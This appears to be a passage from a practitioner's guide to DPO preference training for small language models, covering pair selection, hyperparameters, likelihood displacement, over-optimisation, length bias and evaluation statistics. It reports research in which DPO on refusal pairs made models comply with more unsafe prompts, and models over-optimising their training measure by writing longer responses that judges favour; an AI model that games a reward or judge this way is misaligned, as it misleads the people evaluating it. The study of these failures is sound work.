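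### Which pairs to build

For a general assistant of 7 to 8 billion parameters that has already been through SFT, the cheapest sensible choice is to generate the responses with two smaller models from one family. The larger of the two should be about as good as the model in training, and its responses should score at least half a point out of five higher than the smaller model's when a judge rates a sample. There is little reason to pay for much stronger chosen responses unless the assistant lacks a skill that the stronger model has. Pairs with a small gap in quality are a poor choice, even if both responses are excellent.

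For a model of up to about 3 billion parameters, developers should probably start with varied responses from other models and switch to the model's own responses only when a judge prefers them. The evidence for this at small sizes is thin and comes from Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but developers can run the four-way comparison themselves before choosing a source, since it needs only a few hundred prompts and a judge.

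For tasks where a program can check the answers, such as code and mathematics, the best pairs so far combine correct solutions from a strong model with failed attempts from a smaller one. The rejected responses should not be failed attempts by the model being trained. Any such experiment should also include an SFT run on the same correct solutions, to show whether the rejected responses contributed anything.

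For safety data, sampling both responses from the same model is more cautious, because authorship then can't reveal which response was chosen. If the developer has to use two models, they should first measure which is safer, since the larger model is not reliably the safer one.

To study a single trait, researchers need pairs that differ only in that trait, which they usually make by editing one response into the other. In some pairs, the rejected response should have too much of the trait. Otherwise, if the trait is the use of headings, for example, the model gets no training signal to stop at six rather than 81.

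## Training a small model and spotting failure

A DPO run has few settings: the checkpoint to start from, beta, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data (epochs), and whether to train all the parameters or only a small added set. Small models are sensitive to most of them. A bad run can be hard to recognise because the loss can keep falling and the margin can keep growing while the responses get worse.

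Published settings vary widely, but the runs in these three papers all used batches of 128 pairs. *SmolLM2* describes the run that produced Hugging Face's 1.7-billion-parameter model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise forum posts. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) compared DPO with two other objectives on four models.

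| Model | Pairs | Beta | Learning rate for DPO | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | UltraFeedback | 0.5 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | 92,000 pairs of summaries | seven values | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 |
| SmolLM2-135M | UltraFeedback and Orca | 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 | $5\times10^{-4}$ | 5 |
| SmolLM2-360M | same | same | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with LoRA | same | same | $5\times10^{-4}$ | 5 |
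| Llama-3-8B, with LoRA | same | same | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 5 |

The highest learning rate in the table is 1,000 times the lowest, which turns out to matter a lot when comparing results across sizes.

### Starting checkpoint

According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, almost every effective recipe begins with SFT, because most base models are too unrefined to benefit from anything more advanced. The starting checkpoint for DPO should have had SFT but not DPO, and a model's name doesn't always make this clear. The public "Instruct" versions of SmolLM2 have already had DPO on UltraFeedback, so Najafi and Fyshe ran SFT on the base models themselves, using about 460,000 examples. Training an Instruct version on UltraFeedback again will produce little improvement on pairs the model has already learned.

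Very small models may also need easier SFT data. For the 135M and 360M versions, *SmolLM2* reports removing function calling and the hardest conversations.

Developers often test pretraining choices on a smaller model first, but Hugging Face almost never does this for post-training, because behaviour depends too much on the particular model and the runs are short enough to repeat on the target model. It also recommends chatting with intermediate checkpoints. This exposed a bug that had deleted every system message from SmolLM3's training data but had not shown up in the benchmark scores.

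### Beta, learning rate and epochs

With a lower beta, the model has to move further from its reference before a pair stops contributing much to training. The log-probability gap between the two responses has to grow by 4.4 with beta at 0.5, by 22 with beta at 0.1, and by 220 with beta at 0.01 for the pair's weight in the gradient to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. With beta at 0.01, most pairs keep pushing the model away from its reference for the whole run.

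Najafi and Fyshe found that a low beta can work briefly. With beta at 0.01, SmolLM2-360M beat its own SFT checkpoint in 71.8% of comparisons after one epoch, the highest win rate in their paper, but only 53.2% by the fifth epoch. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 44.7% to 11.8% with the same beta, while a beta of 0.05 brought it to 51.4% late in training. A low beta therefore needs early stopping, and the right value depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs.

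DPO usually needs a much lower learning rate than SFT. Hugging Face trained SmolLM2 with a rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for DPO. One likely reason is that SFT pulls the model towards fixed texts, whereas DPO can lower the probability of rejected responses without limit.

Najafi and Fyshe chose their learning rates from six candidates between $10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$, using ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. For two of the four models, this picked the highest candidate. Ranking accuracy is a poor guide for this choice. In the Pythia runs, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between ranking accuracy and win rate among models of the same size, and training loss predicted win rate no better. Judging what the model writes is a better way to choose settings.

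The choice between full training and LoRA depends mostly on memory. Training all the parameters with the usual optimiser, Adam, takes about 16 bytes per parameter before counting the text in the batch. That is about 27 gigabytes for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which fits on one 80-gigabyte processor, and 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, which doesn't. LoRA also avoids storing a separate reference model, because switching off the added parameters restores the original. Najafi and Fyshe trained all the parameters of the SmolLM2 models and used LoRA for the Llama models, so a reader can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size or model family in their results.

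Preference pairs can apparently be short without harming a model's long-context ability. Hugging Face cut SmolLM2's preference data to 1,024 tokens, and the model could still handle 8,000. SmolLM3, however, lost some of its long-context ability. Argonne National Laboratory's *llm post training* (2026) lists its training stages as SFT, anchored preference optimisation and then model merging, which combthe parameters of several checkpoints, to recover that ability. Preference training may not have caused the loss, because Hugging Face also trained SmolLM3 on 140 billion tokens of reasoning data before SFT.

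### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability during DPO, doesn't show up in the loss. The table compares the pair from the earlier example with a more severe case, again with beta at 0.1.

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response gains | −42 → −40 | −50 → −55 | +0.2 and −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
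| Both responses lose | −42 → −46 | −50 → −61 | −0.4 and −1.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

In the bottom row, the chosen response has become about 55 times less probable and the rejected one about 60,000 times less probable, so some other responses must have become more probable. A response with a log-probability of −42 already had almost no probability, but the parameter changes that lowered it also affect similar responses, which together may make up much of what the model writes.

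An invented example shows how training can favour a response opposite in meaning to the chosen one. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and also has a vector for every token. It scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's vector, then converts the scores into probabilities. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the chosen token is "No", with vector (2, 1), and the rejected token is "Never", with vector (3, 0). The direction is (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1).

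| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76% |

After training, "No" is 63 times as probable as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the training succeeded by DPO's measure. But the two tokens' vectors are similar, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share. The remaining direction points away from negation, which favours "Yes".

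In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to respond with a single token indicating agreement or disagreement. They ran DPO separately on each of ten prompts, measured the largest drop in the chosen token's probability in each run, and averaged the results.

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
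|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, the probability went mainly to other spellings of "Yes", so a very large drop did no harm. One prompt and one token were enough to cause displacement, so it doesn't require long responses or conflicts between pairs. It also occurred in base models without SFT.

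For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $H_c$ and $H_r$ for the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over all the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement for such pairs. Razin and colleagues tested this by sorting UltraFeedback by score, taking five groups of 512 pairs from lowest to highest, and running DPO on each group separately. The order of the groups matched the severity of displacement exactly. Training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more probable. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings alone predicted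 displacement. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

### When training to refuse produces compliance

*Unintentional Unalignment* shows that DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts even when refusal is the only goal of the training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Gemma-2B-IT and two from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set, and a judge model marked which responses were refusals. They preferred refusals to compliance and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

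The models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair resembles training a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Refusal rates fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs, and also when they trained only on pairs in which both responses complied.

If a developer follows the advice to sample both responses in a safety pair from one model, many of the pairs may contain two refusals or two compliant answers. The developer should keep only the pairs with one of each, even if that means discarding most of the data.

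Razin and colleagues tested three remedies:

- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Refusal rates rose above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rates fell again.
- They added an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for keeping the chosen response probable. In the worked example, this term separates the two outcomes, because −46 is worse than −40. It prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less than filtering did.
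- They trained on responses from a variety of models, with human labels, instead of the model's own. The chosen responses became more probable, and refusal rates did not fall.

The filtered set is much smaller than the original, so training on it takes fewer steps, which would limit displacement by itself. But a shorter run alone wouldn't explain why refusals increased. Filtering out near-duplicate behaviour seems the best starting point, and the SFT term can be added with little extra compute.

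SmolLM3's anchored preference optimisation changes the loss itself. The usual form of this loss separates the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses and also compares each reward with zero, so the loss rises if the chosen response becomes less probable and nothing else changes.

Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement is often harmless in ordinary chat training. Rafailov and colleagues argue that some of it is necessary. If SFT used the chosen responses, those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's own samples is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can never be positive, and the average implicit reward of chosen responses has to fall as the model changes. In their Pythia runs, win rates rose at first as this reward fell, and dropped only later. A negative chosen reward is therefore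 a reason to read some outputs rather than stop the run.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that a model keeps improving on the measure it trains on while its quality under an outside judge rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reinforcement learning. They let one reward model stand in for human judgement, trained a second one on its labels, and optimised language models against the second. For reinforcement learning, their results followed a curve in $d$, the square root of the divergence from the reference model:

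$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true reward, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. If true reward peaks at a divergence of 10, the gain falls to zero at about 74.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that the same thing would happen. In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether it did, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of beta and three losses: DPO, IPO (aims for a fixed margin) and SLiC (stops increasing the margin once it is large enough). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

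For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the models diverged from their reference. The 1B model did worst. With the same beta, it moved much further from its reference than the larger models, and its quality started to fall almost immediately. IPO kept the models closer to the reference, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Many of the 6.9B runs with a weak penalty also peaked early, within the first quarter of their only epoch. An epoch of 92,000 pairs has about 720 steps, so these runs peaked by about step 180, and the learning rate only reached its full value at step 150. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the location of any one peak is uncertain, but the pattern recurred across sizes and losses. An appendix reports the same rise and fall for Gemma-2-2B on HH-RLHF.

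The Gao curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as the Gao curve. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow the Gao formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference pairs constrain the model. Suppose a dataset contains the same two responses twice, with opposite labels, and the reference model assigns them equal probability. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also assigns them equal probability. That is true of a model that produces each half the time, but also of one that almost never produces either and instead generates something absent from the data. They confirmed in a toy problem with a single preference pair that DPO can shift a lot of probability to sequences absent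 from the training data.

SmolLM2-360M's win rate fell over five epochs, which looks like the same effect in a newer model. For a small model, it makes sense to save a checkpoint every eighth of an epoch and have a judge compare several of them before running a second epoch.

### Growth in response length

Over-optimised models often write too much. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training, even after the win rate stopped improving. DPO had exaggerated the preference for length already present in the labels.

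The loss contributes to this because it sums log-probabilities over a response's tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 100-token response gains 1 and a 500-token response gains 5. The model can therefore widen the margin by the same amount with a much smaller change per token when the chosen response is long.

Park and colleagues' correction subtracts a small penalty $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the original objective. With this change, the DPO derivation adds $\alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)$ to the margin, where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with an extra margin of 1, which lowers its initial weight from 0.5 to 0.27. If the rejected response is 100 tokens longer, the weight rises to 0.73, so training concentrates on pairs where length can't explain the preference.

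The correction doesn't prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues applied it to Pythia-2.8B, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse than without it. The corrected model did better than plain DPO on length-adjusted win rates, but worse when both stayed close to the reference model.

They also measured how well response length alone predicts a model's implicit reward. It predicted the reward much better for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and better for models that had stayed close to their reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to its reference, learns simple features first. If so, raising beta to stop over-optimisation could make a small model rely more on length.

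*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss counts the likelihood of long responses. It reports that responses became 10 to 40% shorter and performance improved, especially in reasoning.

A developer might prefer to fix the length problem by deleting the pairs in which the chosen response is much longer, but this could make displacement worse. A larger share of the remaining pairs would have a longer rejected response, and Razin and colleagues found that such pairs tend to have high CHES scores.

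### Objectives compared from 135 million to 8 billion parameters

In October 2025, Najafi and Fyshe ran the broadest comparison of objectives at small sizes. They trained SmolLM2 135M and 360M, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B with DPO, SimPO (a DPO variant without a reference model) and their own method, MMPO. Two judge models compared each trained model with its SFT checkpoint on the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts. The win rates are corrected for length, and 50% means no change. They measured general ability as average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

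| Model | Method | Best win rate | General ability at that point | Best general ability | Win rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | MMPO | 68.1 | 34.1 | 34.4 | 61.9 |
| SmolLM2-135M | DPO | 16.3 | 32.8 | 33.1 | 6.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | MMPO | 67.5 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 66.5 |
| SmolLM2-360M | DPO | 71.8 | 35.0 | 36.6 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMPO | 67.3 | 43.9 | 46.7 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO | 51.5 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 46.6 |
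| Llama-3-8B | MMPO | 63.4 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 64.5 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 64.0 |

A higher win rate usually came with some loss of general ability. For SmolLM2-360M, the DPO checkpoint with the best win rate scored 1.6 points lower on the general tests than the one with the best general score. Najafi and Fyshe conclude that MMPO offers a better trade-off than DPO for the three smaller models and is far less sensitive to beta. For the 8B model, DPO was better on both measures.

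The published code for MMPO suggests a different reading. Each response gets a score, $s_c$ or $s_r$, which is the model's log-probability plus a term that depends only on the reference model and fixed settings. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(e^{s_c}+e^{s_r}\big) - \log\sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

But $\log\sigma(s_c - s_r)$ equals $s_c - \log(e^{s_c}+e^{s_r})$, so the two logarithms of sums cancel and leave $\mathcal{L} = -s_c$. The rejected response no longer appears in the loss, so MMPO as written is SFT on the chosen responses. Beta appears only in a term that training can't change, which would explain why the results hardly depend on it.

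The comparison is still useful because it tests DPO against imitation at four model sizes. Imitation worked well for the small models, probably because the chosen responses came from far stronger models. That fits Geng and colleagues' finding that SFT helps when the responses are better than the model's own. It fits less well with Zephyr, a 7B model that got worse after SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses.

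Learning rate explains DPO's poor results better than model size does, so they don't show that DPO fails below 1 billion parameters. DPO did badly on SmolLM2-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, the two models trained at $5\times10^{-4}$, and well on the other two, whose learning rates were 10 and 50 times lower. The 135M model's rate was also 500 times the one Hugging Face used for SmolLM2-1.7B. Najafi and Fyshe chose the learning rate by ranking accuracy. Rerunning DPO on the 135M model at $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and choosing by win rate instead, would take little compute and would settle whether the learning rate was the cause.

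Random guessing on the ten general-ability tests would score about 29%, so the 135M model, at 33 or 34%, has little ability to lose. The best win rates are the highest across three betas and five epochs, chosen using the test itself, which favours the method whose scores vary most between checkpoints.

Other results show that DPO needn't damage a small model's general ability. When Djuhera and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B on the Tulu 3 mix, its scores rose on all nine of their knowledge, reasoning and common-sense tests, though often by less than a point. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs lowered eight of the nine scores, while training on UltraFeedback raised five and lowered four.

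### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The loss at the first step is not 0.69 | The trained model and the reference differ, or process the text differently | Compute the same response's log-probability with both models before training |
| The loss stays near 0.69 | Learning rate too low, or labels close to random | Try to overfit 200 clean pairs. If that works, suspect the labels |
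| Responses don't end, or run into the user's next turn | Missing SFT, or a different chat format in training | Sample from the starting checkpoint with the same format |
| The margin grows while both implicit rewards fall | Likelihood displacement, which may be harmless | Sample new responses to training prompts and see what has replaced the chosen ones |
| Refusals fall after training on refusals | Pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply | Remove those pairs and repeat the run |
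| Ranking accuracy rises while the win rate falls | Over-optimisation | Judge checkpoints from the first epoch, then try a larger beta |
| Responses get steadily longer | A preference for length in the labels, amplified by DPO | Plot implicit reward against length, and compare win rates with and without a length correction |
| The win rate is far below 50% | Learning rate too high | Read 20 responses, then rerun at a tenth of the rate |
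| The win rate rises while general benchmarks fall | Too many epochs, or a narrow dataset | Test an earlier checkpoint, then a broader mix of pairs |
| DPO does no better than SFT on the chosen responses | The rejected responses add nothing useful | Change the source of the rejected responses and keep the chosen ones fixed |

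## Measuring whether the preference was learned

Researchers usually judge a DPO run by its ranking accuracy, its win rate or its scores on standard benchmarks. A run can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged, so a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in another.

| Measure | What it measures | What it misses | How it misleads with small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | Whether the model scores existing responses in the labelled order | What the model writes itself | A crude rule such as "longer is better" can account for most of it |
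| Win rate | A judge's opinion of the model's own responses | Whether the judge liked the content or the style | A weak model loses nearly every comparison with a strong one, and longer responses win more often |
| Benchmark scores | Skills with checkable answers | Tone, layout, tact and much else that preference pairs teach | Scores near chance hide real changes |

### Ranking by implicit reward or by plain probability

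"Ranking accuracy" has two meanings in the literature. In some papers, a pair counts as correct if the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. In others, it counts as correct if the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability, regardless of the reference model. The two measures can disagree, as the following invented pair shows with beta set to 0.1.

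| Response | Reference log-probability | Trained log-probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −60 | −57 | +0.3 |
| Rejected | −50 | −52 | −0.2 |

The model ranks this pair correctly by implicit reward, with a margin of 0.5, but wrongly by plain probability. The rejected response was about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one before training and is still about 150 times as probable after it, so the model has learned something, but not enough to reverse the order.

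Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, ranked the responses in each pair by their plain probability under the trained model. They argue that this matters more in practice than the ratio to the reference model's probability, since people sample responses from the trained model alone. They also ranked responses by average log-probability per token, because longer responses usually have lower probabilities. The table gives both accuracies in percent, with plain probability first. AlpacaFarm is a set of pairs that several people judged.

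| Model | HH-RLHF | SHP | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | 46.2 / 49.5 | 23.5 / 43.9 | 41.5 / 54.5 |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5 / 50.9 | 23.4 / 42.5 | 42.1 / 54.3 |
| Tulu 2 7B before DPO | 46.7 / 51.8 | 23.4 / 44.4 | 41.9 / 53.2 |
| Tulu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1 / 51.4 | 23.4 / 45.3 | 42.1 / 53.4 |

Guessing would score 50%. DPO changed none of these figures by more than 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error for samples of up to 1,000 pairs. Zephyr did no better on UltraFeedback, its own training data. The test there was to rank all four responses to a prompt correctly, which guessing achieves about 4% of the time. Zephyr's score went from 1.5% after SFT to 1.8% after DPO.

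Chen and colleagues explain this by the reference model's starting preferences. Write $c$ for the reference model's log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. The trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability only once the DPO loss on that pair has fallen to

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

In the invented pair $c$ is 10, so the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31. If $c$ were 50, the loss would have to fall to 0.007. The pair's weight in the gradient would then also be about 0.007, so the pair would have almost no further effect on training. A difference in length can easily produce a gap of 50. If each extra token lowers the log-probability by half a unit, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts 50 behind.

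They tested the explanation by training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three seeds each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly by the time validation loss was lowest. DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

They also calculate that a perfectly optimised Zephyr would have a plain accuracy between 90% and 100% on AlpacaFarm, depending on beta, instead of 42%. This comparison is harsh because it assumes that Zephyr was trained on the AlpacaFarm pairs and reached the exact optimum, which no real run does.

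It's also doubtful that low plain accuracy is a failure. A good 200-word explanation can be worded in an enormous number of ways, each extremely improbable, while a one-line brush-off can be worded in only a few. So a model could explain things properly nearly every time and still assign one particular explanation a lower probability than one particular brush-off. On HH-RLHF, the old and weak GPT-2 scored 46.0% and Llama 2 7B scored 46.3%. A measure that can't separate those two models probably reflects response length more than quality. The study does establish that DPO can greatly reduce its loss without changing which response is more probable, so high implicit-reward accuracy doesn't show which response the model is more likely to write.

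Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built on this finding in *FocalPO*. They reasoned that if DPO rarely fixes misranked pairs, training should give them less weight. They multiply the loss for each pair by $p^{0.05}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the observed label. For a pair with $p$ at 0.1, this lowers the weight in the gradient from 0.90 to about 0.71. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 54.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 22.5%, compared with 20.6%. Giving misranked pairs extra weight produced worse results than DPO.

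This is some evidence that DPO's emphasis on misranked pairs is unhelpful, but it doesn't test the explanation based on the reference model. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier result in terms of errors in the implicit reward, and they compute $p$ from the implicit reward too. Before training, all implicit rewards are zero, so there are no such errors to correct. Wrong labels may better explain the gain, since DPO gives mislabelled pairs extra weight and FocalPO reduces that weight.

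### Why a better ranker may write no better

Ranking accuracy and win rate can move in opposite directions within a single run. Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia-2.8B during DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at intervals. Early on, win rate rose along with ranking accuracy, measured by plain probability. Later, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still falling. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. The pattern looks like the over-optimisation seen in other Pythia runs.

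*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example of how this can happen without any noise. A model has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, where $\theta$ is the model's only adjustable parameter. At $\theta = 0$ all three are equally likely, so the average reward is 1.

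Suppose that 90% of the pairs compare A with C. DPO will raise $\theta$ because those pairs dominate the loss. This correctly ranks A above C, but it also makes B, the best response, less likely. At $\theta = 1$ the model ranks 90% of pairs correctly, but its average reward has dropped to about 0.85. The paper reports that DPO raises the average reward when the data contains equal numbers of all three comparisons. The parameters of a real network also affect many responses at once, and a smaller network has less capacity to treat them separately.

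Explicit reward models raise the same problem, since developers choose them by ranking accuracy and then use them to train other models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy, not from the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The reward models' accuracies ranged from 44% to 77%, and the result was the same whether they scored relevance, factuality or completeness.

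The word "paradox" overstates this evidence. Many reward models are moderately accurate and only one can be the most accurate, so if the results are noisy, the reward model that produces the best result will usually be a moderately accurate one. The reward models also differed in how long they had trained, so the effect could come from overtraining rather than accuracy. The final evaluation used three other reward models, with accuracies of 70 to 78%. The experiments used PPO and a single dataset, and the paper lists the narrow dataset and the single reward-model architecture as limitations.

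*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Its predecessor, *RewardBench* (2024), also accepts DPO models, which it scores by implicit reward. The new version has 1,865 prompts, mostly new. Most have one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25% on them. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Malik and colleagues then checked in two ways whether the scores predict anything useful.

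In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 responses, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. Benchmark score was less informative for PPO training, which was tested with 17 reward models on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all led to about the same performance, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they were built on a different model from the one being trained or had been trained on different prompts.

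The difference between the two uses makes sense because best-of-N only uses the reward model to rank existing responses, which is what the benchmark tests. Training changes the responses, and as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, good predictions on the original responses don't guarantee good behaviour on the new ones. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences in reward. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that how widely the scores vary across a language model's responses affects how useful the reward model is for training. If it scores the better of two responses 0.51 and the other 0.49, the order is right but the language model has little to learn from.

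Some ranking mistakes also matter less than others. Putting two terrible responses in the wrong order does little harm if the language model never writes either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusts ranking accuracy for the harm each error does in training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the adjusted figure usually correlates better than plain accuracy with the trained model's performance, but the correlation can still be weak.

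The choice of test pairs may matter as much as the formula. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same Tulu 3 model with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained over 60%. Ranking accuracy can therefore be informative when the test pairs resemble the intended use. It still seems best to treat ranking accuracy as a minimum requirement, because a model that can't rank the pairs probably hasn't learned the preference, but learning to rank them may not improve what the model writes.

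### How much a small gain shows

Suppose a model ranks 65% of 500 unseen pairs correctly. The 95% interval is

$$0.65 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{500}} = 0.65 \pm 0.042$$

If a model scores 65% on 500 pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 69%. If another model scores 67% on a different 500 pairs, the 2-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 6 points. Measuring a single model's accuracy to within 2 points either way takes about 2,200 pairs. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but comparisons from the same HH-RLHF conversation are not.

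Testing both models on the same pairs helps because only the pairs on which they differ affect the comparison. On 500 pairs, a gain from 65% to 67% is a net gain of 10 pairs. If the new model fixes 35 pairs and breaks 25, the gain is 2 points give or take 3, which could easily be chance. If it fixes 15 and breaks 5, the gain is 2 points give or take 1.7, which is just about convincing. Papers can usually report these two counts in one sentence, and the counts are more useful than a second decimal place.

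Win rates have the same problem. With the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. Scores on part of a benchmark are even less certain. The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts, so a score of 40% there is uncertain by nearly 8 points.

None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. If three seeds give accuracies of 63%, 65% and 68%, their mean is 65.3%, but the 95% interval for that mean is about 6 points either way, because three runs are too few to estimate the variation well. More test pairs won't fix this. Training both methods with the same seeds and data order, then comparing them seed by seed, helps. If one method scores higher by a similar amount on all three seeds, that's more persuasive than two averages.

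Benchmarks are also hard to use with models of around 1 billion parameters, which often score close to chance. On a test with four options, a model that can answer a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest scores $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 28% therefore means that it can answer about 4% of the questions. If training raised that to 5%, a large relative improvement, the score would rise by only 0.75 points, and with 1,000 questions the margin of error is 2.8 points. Averaging many such tests doesn't solve this, because the tests at chance dilute any gain on the others. It's better to choose, before training, a few benchmarks on which the starting model scores well above chance and well below the maximum.

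A win rate against a strong opponent can be uninformative for the same reason. Alpaca 7B, an early fine-tuned Llama model, wins 2.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, or about 21 of the 805 prompts. A small model's own SFT checkpoint is a more useful opponent, because an unchanged model scores 50% and the win rate has room to rise or fall.

### Judges that favour length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a model can raise its win rate by writing longer responses. They tested several models with a request to be concise, with no instruction about length, and with a request for as much detail as possible. They compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard responses, so its win rate without an instruction was 50% by definition. Asking for concise responses lowered it to 22.9%, and asking for detail raised it to 64.3%.

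Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form, the probability that the model wins on a prompt is

$$\sigma\Big(q + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}\Big)$$

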